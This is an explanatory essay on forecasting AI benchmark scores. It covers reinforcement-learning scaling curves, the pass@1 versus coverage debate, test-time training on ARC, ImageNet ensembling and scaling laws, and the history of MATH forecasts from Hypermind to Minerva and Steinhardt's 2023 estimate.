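R is the average share of correct samples, or pass@1, on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, and C is the compute spent so far. R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. This is the logistic curve used for longer reasoning, with a floor and ceiling added.

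In the longest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-curve fitted to the first half of the run, excluding the earliest stage, predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score levelled off at about 65%. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 100%. Dropping a few more of the early points lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 74% but left the S-curve's unchanged. The researchers also repeated a shorter run three times, and the fitted ceilings were all within 1.5 points of their centre.

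The test was easier than it sounds because at most about three points were left to predict. With the fitted values for that run (C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours and B of 1.70), the model had made 93% of its total gain halfway through the run and would reach 98% by the end. A forecast made at 5,000 GPU-hours would have been far more useful but far less certain, because the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from its early part.

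The ceiling also depends on the training recipe as much as on the model. In one comparison, doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning during training raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but moved the midpoint from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 11,300, so the recipe with the lower ceiling would have looked better early on. Some recipes broke down, which an S-curve can't predict. One run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more of the model's attempts hit the length limit.

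Khatri and colleagues measured scores on held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems, but a benchmark forecast has to predict scores on problems from outside that collection. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to scores on separate benchmarks over 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the scores of a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while those of a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicts. Forecasts for mathematics were reliable in both cases, but those for coding and planning were less so.

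### Does reinforcement learning make new problems solvable?

The S-curve describes pass@1, but two models with almost the same pass@1 after training can have very different coverage. In the invented benchmark with three kinds of problem, suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance of success on the easy half from 0.5 to 0.9. It might also raise the chance on the long shots from 0.01 to 0.1, or it might make the model stop using the unusual approaches that the long shots require.

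| Model | Pass@1 | Coverage at 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25% | 69% |
| After training, long shots rise to 0.1 | 48% | 80% |
| After training, long shots fall to zero | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real training resembles the last row. They compared base models, which have had no reinforcement learning, with trained versions of the same models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva set of mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 samples. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning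 makes a model more likely to give answers it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

A base model given a hundred attempts may reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On the harder AIME contest, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the base model's results on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to settle the question for hard mathematics. Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Xumeng Wen and others in which grading the reasoning as well as the final answer changed the comparison between base and trained models.

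Another reply is that the training was too short. For ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the training produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

Cheng and colleagues (2026) found support for parts of both positions. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems and drew up to 1,024 samples per test problem. The most common result, as Yue and colleagues had described, was higher pass@1 and lower coverage at 1,024 samples. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its coverage at 1,024 samples rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma's coverage on BoxNet also rose, even though its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data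 reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's coverage on CodeContests.

Cheng and colleagues also compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, yet 12.7% of the trained model's attempts used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16. Training may not have created those approaches, because one that the base model uses in 1% of its attempts has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16. They also prove, in a simplified model of training, that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can raise or lower coverage.

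Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as new. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the base model could already reach the answer in principle, but anyone drawing 1,000 samples would almost certainly have missed it. For a forecast, coverage matters only at a number of samples that can practically be drawn, and it depends on problems whose chance of success is near one divided by that number. Pass@1 gives little information about those problems. It is safer to expect coverage at large sample counts to fall slightly after reinforcement learning on mathematics, but to allow for a rise where the base model seldom succeeds. It is also safer to draw at least a few dozen samples per problem from the trained model before relying on either expectation. The published comparisons use models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they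 are weaker evidence about the largest models.

Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can widen coverage, since those solutions contain ways of reasoning that the student model would not have produced itself.

### Training on the test problem's own examples

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce one model for the whole benchmark, whereas test-time training produces a temporary one for each problem. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. The procedure is roughly this:

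1. Turn the worked examples into practice puzzles. Hiding the answer to each of three examples in turn, and keeping the other two as a guide, gives three.
2. Multiply them by rotating or mirroring the grids, or swapping colours consistently. Eight rotations and reflections turn three practice puzzles into 24.
3. Train the model briefly on these, often by adjusting only a LoRA add-on.
4. Solve several transformed versions of the real puzzle, undo the transformations, and take a vote among the answers.
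5. Discard the changes to the weights and start the next puzzle from the original model.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes teams in that year's ARC contest that used LoRA and others that retrained the whole model. It also mentions a small model that the team MindsAI had first trained on the public evaluation puzzles, so only that model's results on held-back puzzles count.

*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports how much separate steps raised scores on ARC's private puzzles. Transforming the puzzles and voting raised the score 2.6-fold over a model trained only on ARC-like data beforehand. Training on each puzzle raised it a further threefold. If the two factors multiply, the combined gain is nearly eightfold. Akyürek and colleagues reported that test-time training gave up to six times the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning alone.

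Multiples like these are only possible from a low starting score, since a model that starts above 12.5% can't improve eightfold without exceeding 100%. A sixfold rise from 5% to 30% multiplies the odds of success by about eight, and the same increase in odds would take a model from 50% to 89%. That rise is possible, but a gain measured on weak models is poor evidence that a stronger model would achieve it.

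The method also needs worked examples for each problem and access to the model's weights, requirements that many benchmarks don't meet. Model M's mathematics problems come without examples, so somebody would have to find similar solved problems to train on. A token limit wouldn't fully account for the compute used, because the model trains again for every problem. A forecasting question that permits test-time training should also cap computing time or total compute.

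### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed the *compute-equivalent gain* as a common unit for comparing ways of improving a finished model. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds five points to a family of models' scores on some benchmark, and fine-tuning lifts one of those models from 40% to 52%. Those 12 points equal the gain from 2.4 doublings, so the compute-equivalent gain is 2^2.4, or about 5.3.

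Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20. One of the largest gains, more than 26, came from a verifier that chose among 100 solutions. These gains are estimated from published results rather than new experiments. Each applies only to the benchmark used to estimate it, so a technique with a gain of 20 in mathematics may not help at all in translation.

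Their finding that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training also predates large-scale reinforcement learning, so forecasters can no longer assume that further training adds almost no compute. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open reasoning model of 2025, used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

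Multiplying the gains from two techniques, such as 5x and 20x to get 100x, works only if the techniques fix different failures.

### Why the gains overlap

Tuning and sampling often fix the same failures. Take a problem that a model solves with probability 0.05 per sample, and suppose tuning raises this to 0.5. If an exact check can recognise a right answer, the chance of success is as follows:

| Samples | Before tuning (p = 0.05) | After tuning (p = 0.5) | Gain from tuning (points) |
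|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% | 60 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 100% | 0.6 |

Measured separately from the same starting point, tuning adds 45 points and a hundred samples add 94. Adding both gains to the starting chance of success would give an impossible 144%. After tuning, a hundred samples can add only 50 points, because one sample already succeeds half the time. With a hundred samples, tuning adds less than one point. In the middle row, though, tuning adds more than it does with a single sample, so a fixed discount for overlap would not work. The forecaster has to estimate the single-sample chances of success after tuning, then apply the coverage formula at the sampling budget in question.

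Without an exact check, a right answer at p = 0.05 usually loses a majority vote to a more common mistake, in which case drawing a hundred samples does not help. At p = 0.5, the right answer wins almost every time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. In this setting, tuning makes the samples useful, and tuning and sampling together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate gains.

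Model M scores 52% with one attempt and about 60% with a vote among 50. Suppose that reinforcement learning makes M's most common answer to each problem more common, without changing which answer that is. Pass@1 would rise towards 60%, but the voting score would not change, so combining the two methods would still give about 60%, not 68%. A forecast of 68% would need evidence that training changes M's most common answer from wrong to right on about one problem in twelve. The 50 public problems could provide a rough test of that, as long as none of them were in the training data.

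## ImageNet and the gains from averaging predictions

Researchers used extra computation at test time to improve scores long before language models could reason at length. In image recognition, they ran a network on several versions of the same picture, or ran several networks on the one picture, and averaged the predictions. The standard benchmark was ImageNet, which has tens of thousands of test images, enough to detect gains that would be too small to see on a few hundred mathematics problems.

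### The contest and the 2012 result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which a program had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, some of them as similar as the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) reports that entrants in the 2014 contest had about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for checking their work (the validation set) and 100,000 for the final test. Each image had one correct label, and the organisers ranked entries by *top-5 error*, the share of images for which that label was not among the program's five best guesses. *Top-1 error* counts only the first guess. Subtracting either error from 100% gives a benchmark score.

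In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network now called AlexNet in the ImageNet competition, and it cut the lowest top-5 error from 26.1% to 15.3%, according to *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). Krizhevsky and his co-authors reported that one network had an error of 18.2% and that averaging the predictions of five similar networks lowered it to 16.4%. To reach 15.3%, they added two networks first trained on a larger ImageNet collection with about 22,000 categories. The single network therefore accounted for about eight of the 10.8 points, averaging for about two, and the last step, which combined extra training data with extra networks, for about one. For Clarifai, the 2013 winner, extra data lowered the error only from 11.7% to 11.2%.

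### Averaging probabilities

A network of this kind gives every category a probability for each image. Suppose it is run on three *crops* (rectangles cut from the photograph) and gives "husky" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, with the rest going to "Eskimo dog". A majority vote would choose "Eskimo dog" by two to one. The average probability of "husky" is 0.57, so averaging chooses "husky". Unlike a vote over text answers, averaging takes into account how confident each prediction was. Averaging needs no verifier, but it does need a fixed list of possible answers.

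Averaging helps to the extent that the predictions make different mistakes. As with repeated attempts at one problem, any number of predictions whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging seven predictions leaves 57% of the variance of a single prediction's error, and averaging 144 leaves just over 50%. This variance measures noise in the probabilities. The error rate changes only when that noise had pushed the right label out of the top five. A forecaster should still consider how different the predictions are as well as how many there are.

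### GoogLeNet at six budgets

GoogLeNet, Google's winning ImageNet entry of 2014, is an early and unusually clear example of how much extra computation at test time can raise a score. Szegedy and colleagues trained seven versions of the network and cut up to 144 crops from each image. They resized the image to four sizes, took three squares from each, took six views of each square (the four corners, the centre and the whole square shrunk to fit), and added a mirror image of every view. They then averaged the probabilities over all crops and networks. Taking the maximum over the crops instead gave worse results, much as submitting the top-scoring sample can do worse than a weighted vote.

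The top-5 errors on the validation set were:

| Crops per image | One network | Seven networks | Gain from averaging networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.07% | 8.09% | 1.98 |
| 10 | 9.15% | 7.62% | 1.53 |
| 144 | 7.89% | 6.67% | 1.22 |

With 50,000 images, the standard error of each rate is only about 0.1 points, so luck can't explain these differences.

Using 144 crops alone cut the error by 2.18 percentage points, and using seven networks alone cut it by 1.98. A forecaster who added these two gains would have predicted an error of 5.9% for the combination. Adding the gains in log-odds would have given 6.3%, closer to the true 6.67% but still too optimistic. The gains overlap because extra crops and extra networks correct some of the same images.

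With one network, the first nine additional crops cut the error by about a tenth of a point each, and the next 134 cut it by less than a hundredth each. The gain per doubling, however, rose slightly, from 0.28 points between one and ten crops to 0.33 between ten and 144. One likely reason is that the 144 crops came from four image sizes, which made them more varied. Szegedy and colleagues thought the benefit of more crops became marginal after a reasonable number.

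Adding networks was a better use of test-time computation than adding crops. Seven networks given one crop each did better than one network given ten, and almost as well as one network given 144. But using seven networks means training six more, which a budget that covers only inference compute would leave out. By an oversight, all seven networks started from the same initial weights, which may have made their mistakes more alike and the gain smaller.

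The full setting used 1,008 times as much computation as one network with one crop, or about ten doublings. It added 0.45 to the log-odds of a right answer, or 0.045 per doubling. OpenAI's o1 gained about twice as much per doubling from a majority vote and about nine times as much from longer reasoning, though on a very different kind of problem.

Even so, GoogLeNet needed the extra computation to win. The teams in second and third place had errors of 7.32% and 7.35%, and GoogLeNet would have finished behind both at any of the five settings that used less computation. The better network also mattered, since a single GoogLeNet with one crop had a lower error than Clarifai's winning entry from the year before.

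### Whether the gain carries over to the next network

A forecaster in 2014 might have wanted to know how averaging predictions would affect the accuracy of a network not yet built. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) reports results for two of GoogLeNet's successors, BN-Inception and Inception-v3. The table compares the validation-set results of one network with those of several networks averaged together. The three later systems in the table used 144 crops throughout.

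| System | Networks averaged | Error, one network | Error, average | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 18.2% | 16.4% | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| GoogLeNet | 7 | 7.89% | 6.67% | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| BN-Inception | 6 | 5.82% | 4.9% | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Inception-v3 | 4 | 4.2% | 3.46% | 0.7 | 0.20 |

From GoogLeNet to Inception-v3, the gain from averaging more than halved in percentage points but rose slightly in log-odds. Subtracting GoogLeNet's percentage-point gain from Inception-v3's error of 4.2% gives a forecast of 3.0%, while applying its log-odds gain gives 3.5%, which is almost exactly right. The agreement is partly luck, because the two results averaged different numbers of networks, but the log-odds scale is meant for cases like this.

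The gain from using more crops carried over less well. Going from 10 to 144 crops removed 14% of GoogLeNet's errors, while going from 12 to 144 removed only 6% of Inception-v3's. Even in log-odds, the gain fell by more than half. Perhaps the newer network depended less on the picture's framing.

Systems also differ in how much they gain from averaging networks, so one system's gain can be a poor guide to another's. The 2014 contest included a detection task, in which programs had to find and outline objects. The organisers scored it by mean average precision (higher is better). Averaging six networks raised GoogLeNet's score from 40% to 43.9%, while averaging three raised the Deep Insight team's score from 40.2% to 40.5%.

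### Predicting the error from smaller training runs

Other researchers tried to predict how ImageNet error would fall with more training. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained ResNets, a later family of image networks, on between 1 and 800 images per category. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guess. Above that, the error followed a power law:

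error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training images, and α and β are fitted constants. The exponent β was −0.309 for top-1 error and −0.488 for top-5 error, so each doubling of the training images removed 19% of the top-1 errors and 29% of the top-5 errors. A curve fitted to one measure therefore can't be used to predict the other, even though both are calculated from the same guesses on the same images. The researchers also found that better network designs lowered the curve without making it steeper.

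This was a fit to results that they already had. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019), three of the researchers used the same curve to look ahead. They asked what it would take to cut top-1 error from 19.4%, which they gave as the best result at the time, to 5%. The error has to fall by a factor of 3.88, so the training set has to grow by a factor of

3.88^(1/0.309) ≈ 81

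That is about 103 million images, and by their formula for model size, the network would need to be 12 times larger. The calculation assumes that the power law holds down to 5% error. If 3% of the images were impossible to get right, for example because their labels were wrong, only the error above 3% could shrink, and it would have to fall from 16.4 points to 2. With the same exponent, that would take about 900 times as many images, rather than 81 times as many.

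Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, ran a real test, with the larger results kept out of the fit. Their formula has terms for both the number of training images n and the number of weights m, and a floor:

error ≈ a × n^−α + b × m^−β + c

A further adjustment makes the error level off at the rate for random guessing when n or m is very small. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks of different widths on different shares of ImageNet. They fitted the formula to networks with at most one-sixteenth of the full number of weights and one-eighth of the images, then predicted the errors of the larger runs. The predictions were off by 4.5% of the true error on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. For a network with a true error of 25%, the average miss would be about one percentage point.

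The largest run had 16 times as many weights and eight times as many images as anything in the fit, so this is a good result for a long extrapolation. It applies to one design that grows by a fixed rule, with every other training setting held constant. A forecast of next year's best score also has to allow for new designs, which the formula does not cover. The method also fails if the small runs are still close to random guessing, because they then contain almost no information about the slope.

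A curve can fit the known results closely and still predict badly, so Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, argued that researchers should judge these formulas by their error on larger runs left out of the fit. They released 90 tasks for such tests and reported that their own fitting method extrapolated better than earlier ones. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) used the image tasks to compare several formulas. In each of these tasks, a network trains on part of a collection of about 300 million images, then learns the categories of ImageNet or one of three other image sets from a few examples of each category. The formulas must predict the network's error as it trains on more of the first collection.

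### Two curves that fit equally well

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, used results from published papers, rather than new experiments, to compare the errors of many ImageNet systems with the computation they used. They then projected how much more computation it would take to reduce the error from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5%. A power law gave about 100,000 times more, costing around $100 billion, while an exponential curve gave ten trillion times more. Both fitted the existing results about equally well, so the data gave little reason to choose between projections that differed by a factor of 100 million.

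The power-law answer is uncertain and depends heavily on how computation is measured. When Thompson and colleagues estimated computation from the hardware and time used for training, it grew roughly as the 14th power of the improvement in error. Cutting error from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, so it would take about 116,000 times as much computation (2.3¹⁴). When they instead counted the operations a network performs on a single image, the exponent was 9, and the same improvement would take about 1,800 times as much (2.3⁹). The 95% range around that exponent ran from 7 to 13.9.

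They did not expect anyone to spend such sums, and concluded that deep learning could not reach these targets on current trends and would need much more efficient methods. Their forecast is conditional on those trends, so a system that reached 5% with a better method would not refute it. Researchers also disagree about how fast methods improve. Szegedy and colleagues attributed most of the recent progress to new ideas, and pointed out that GoogLeNet had a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet. Thompson and colleagues found that computation explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet results. A time trend explained another 12%, and implied that three years of better methods improved results as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

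### Human accuracy and the trend of the winners

Human performance, which forecasters often take as a natural limit, varies from person to person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), a survey of the contest, reports the results of two people who studied the categories and then labelled samples of the test. One had a top-5 error of 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other had an error of 12.0%, against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. On 204 images that both people labelled, the survey put the error of an "optimistic" human at 2.4%, apparently by counting an image as right if either person labelled it correctly, which is a form of coverage with two people in place of two samples.

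In May 2013, *Deep Learning of Representations* described computers as far from human level at general object recognition. This was a judgement about the present, with no date or number, and general object recognition is a broader skill than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. But anyone who took it as a guide to ImageNet scores would have been surprised. GoogLeNet came within two points of the better annotator the next year, and by December 2015 an average of four Inception-v3 networks had an error of 3.58%. A forecaster who had treated the better annotator's 5.1% error as the floor would have been wrong within about a year.

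The record of past winners was a better guide. Without extra training data, the winning errors were 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.67% in 2014. A straight line through the last two gives 1.6% for 2015, while repeating the last year's gain in log-odds gives 3.7%, very close to the Inception-v3 result. But this calculation was made with hindsight, and two yearly results are not much to base a trend on. A year earlier, the log-odds rule would have predicted 8.2% for 2014, about 1.5 percentage points too high, while the straight line would have been nearly right at 7.0%.

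### Wrong labels and new test images

As errors fell, the accuracy of the labels mattered more. Hestness and colleagues had listed mislabelled images among the causes of error that training cannot remove, and they suggested using the best human accuracy to estimate how much error would remain. Another problem is that an ImageNet photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mug, but only one of them counts as correct. Top-5 error partly allows for this, unlike top-1 error.

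In 2020 Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the validation images with a more careful procedure. The gains of recent networks were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones, so some of the apparent progress had come from learning quirks of the original labelling. Wrong labels can distort a forecast by limiting the score of a system that answers correctly, as faulty tests later did on SWE-bench Verified, and by letting a system gain points for reproducing the labelling mistakes.

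Changing the images made a larger difference. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Thompson and colleagues cite a performance drop of 11–14% on the new set, several times the 3.4 points that GoogLeNet gained from a thousandfold increase in computation (although Recht's team measured top-1 accuracy). Recht's team found little sign that years of competition had fitted the networks to the old test images, because networks that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and by a larger margin. They thought the new images were slightly harder. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the order of the networks on the new test quite well and still have put every score more than ten points too high.

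## MATH, a forecast that failed and one built from its parts

Forecasters could extend the trend in ImageNet's yearly winning scores, but MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, was only a few months old when they first tried to predict its scores. At that point, no system had solved more than 6.9% of the problems. Forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. The following month, one of the benchmark's creators listed the ways the score could still rise and estimated the gain from each. The resulting forecast was within four points of the next year's result.

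### MATH in 2021

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from high-school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. Each has one final answer, such as 2/3, that a program can check. The researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

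The best model, a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics exercises, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, more than 100 times larger but without that training, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, if each tenfold increase in size kept adding the same number of points. Two of their GPT-2 scores lead to the same figure. TheLLM scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, a gain of 1.28 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33.1 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, which gives about 10³⁵ parameters.

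A straight line in log-odds through the same two scores reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters. That is still far too many to build, but it is 10¹⁶ times fewer than Hendrycks and colleagues projected, so the two scores were a very weak basis for a long extrapolation. Their projection assumed that existing trends would continue, and they wrote that large gains would probably need new methods.

### The Hypermind contest

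Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped create MATH, recalled in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), that he had commissioned benchmark forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The contest ran from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

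The other three benchmarks were MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects; Something Something v2, a test of video recognition; and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how well a program recognises small images that somebody has altered to fool it. Between 60 and 70 people took part. They gave a full probability distribution for each date, and the scoring rule rewarded them for stating the probabilities they really believed. These were the results for June 2022:

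| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Difference (points) | Difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, and the other two fell inside. If the ranges were well calibrated and the four benchmarks were unrelated, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. But better language models raise both MATH and MMLU scores, so the number of misses is weaker evidence of overconfidence than that figure suggests. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the number of misses.

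### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The winning system on MATH was Google's Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They started with PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They kept the formulas, which earlier collections of web text had often omitted. They then drew 64 samples per problem and submitted the most common answer.

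They did the same with two smaller versions of PaLM, using 256 samples each:

| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | After mathematical training | After the vote | Gain from training (log-odds) | Gain from the vote (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% | 2.38 | 0.73 |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% | 2.11 | 0.70 |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% | 1.66 | 0.69 |

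The vote roughly doubled the odds of a right answer at every model size, so its gain in log-odds was almost constant. In percentage points, it seems to have helped the largest model most, adding 16.7 points against 11.3 for the smallest. Someone who had measured the log-odds gain on the 8-billion-parameter model could have predicted the vote's effect on the largest one to within about a point. The gain from mathematical training shrank as the models grew, but the models also got different amounts of it. The smallest trained on 164 billion tokens and the largest on 26 billion, less than one pass through the collection.

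Minerva does not seem to have memorised the test. Lewkowycz and colleagues searched the training web pages for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement among its samples. None of the questions appeared in the 250 closest matches. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems also did not clearly lower accuracy.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2021

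The small effect of model size was predictable. Extending the line of 1.28 points per tenfold increase from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to PaLM's 540 billion gives about 10%, not far from PaLM's actual 8.8%. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 had been fine-tuned on MATH's training problems and PaLM had not. The 10³⁵ estimate was wrong because it held everything except model size constant.

Forecasters also had evidence that training on mathematics would help, but they didn't know how much. Hendrycks and colleagues had built a collection of about five million exercises, and a model trained on it did as well as one 130 times larger that was not. But at 1.28 points per tenfold increase in size, making a model 130 times larger would add only 2.7 points, while Minerva's mathematical training added 24.8. A forecaster could reasonably have expected somebody to train a large model on mathematical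 text and still have predicted a small gain.

Early results wrongly suggested that step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help. GPT-2 scored 6.9% when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote out a solution first. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes spoiled the rest of the solution, and thought writing out solutions might help once models became more reliable. By 2022 it did help, and Minerva wrote out a solution before each answer. The breakdown has no separate row for this improvement because PaLM's 8.8% already includes it.

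The Codex paper had shown in July 2021 that drawing many samples helps with programming. Majority voting on language models' written solutions, the version that Minerva used, came from work published in 2022, after the contest had closed. Even a forecaster who knew that a vote would double the odds could have gone wrong by applying it to the existing record of 6.9%, which gives 12.9%, almost exactly the forecast that failed. The vote added 16.7 points only because mathematical training had already raised the score to 33.6%.

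So the contest's forecasters could have named most of Minerva's ingredients but had little basis for predicting 50%. They had reason, though, to make their distributions much wider. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. That one case was enough to justify giving a jump on MATH more than a negligible chance, though it didn't make a jump likely.

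### The forecasters' excuses

Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast distribution could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He had not reached the limit on MATH. He would have given high MATH scores more weight if the website had let him combine several curves, but he was 90% sure that the result, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. The website's restrictions may therefore explain part of his miss on MMLU, but they explain little of his miss on MATH.

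Low pay might also have played a part, but a separate MATH forecast made with more money, more flexible software and more relevant experience was no better. The prize money was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over four dates, or about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt had paid around $2,500 for the separate forecast, which came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members used software that allowed a distribution of any shape. Their forecast for the best score in 2026 had 50.3% at about the 75th percentile, so they saw roughly one chance in four that models would pass by 2026 a score they reached in 2022.

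Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. In 2021 he was surprised that the contest's forecasters predicted more than 50% by 2025, and he called 80% by 2028 "wild", though consistent with their trend.

The best excuse for the 12.7% forecast is that Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous published record was 6.9%, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had waited a day. A good distribution for that date needed two peaks, one near the old record in case nobody published a better result, and a broader one at much higher scores in case somebody did. A forecast near 13% fitted neither case well. The timing does not excuse the same forecasters' predictions of 21% for June 2023 and 31% for June 2024, because a one-day delay would not have affected those.

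The published record had also fallen behind what existing models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, on MATH for comparison, and it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the record. No comparable score for that model on the whole benchmark had been published before.

### Steinhardt's forecast for 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt predicted the best MATH score on 30 June 2023 (*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, 2022). He and his research group spent an hour looking up figures and making forecasts before and after discussing them. He estimated the score in several ways and combined the results.

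**Listing the possible improvements.** Minerva left some obvious things undone, and the group guessed how much each could add:

| Possible improvement | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Choosing answers by something better than a majority vote | 8, possibly up to 25 |
| More mathematical training | 5 |
| A base model trained on more text for its size | 4 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3–5, possibly up to 10 |
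| A larger model | about 2 |

Some of these guesses came from earlier results. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model had shown that PaLM was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Judging by a chart in the PaLM paper, using the same computation better was worth about as much as making the model four times larger. Minerva's 540-billion-parameter version, 8.7 times the size of its 62-billion one, had scored about 7 points higher. If each doubling in size adds the same amount, a fourfold increase adds 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7, or 4.5 points, close to the 4 in the table.

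Steinhardt's median forecast was that a serious attempt on MATH by a large organisation would raise the score by 21 points, to about 71%, with a one-in-four chance of a gain below 14 points and a one-in-five chance of one above 28. The median is only slightly below the sum of the table's central estimates, 22 to 24 points, so Steinhardt made little allowance for overlap between improvements or for improvements that nobody would try.

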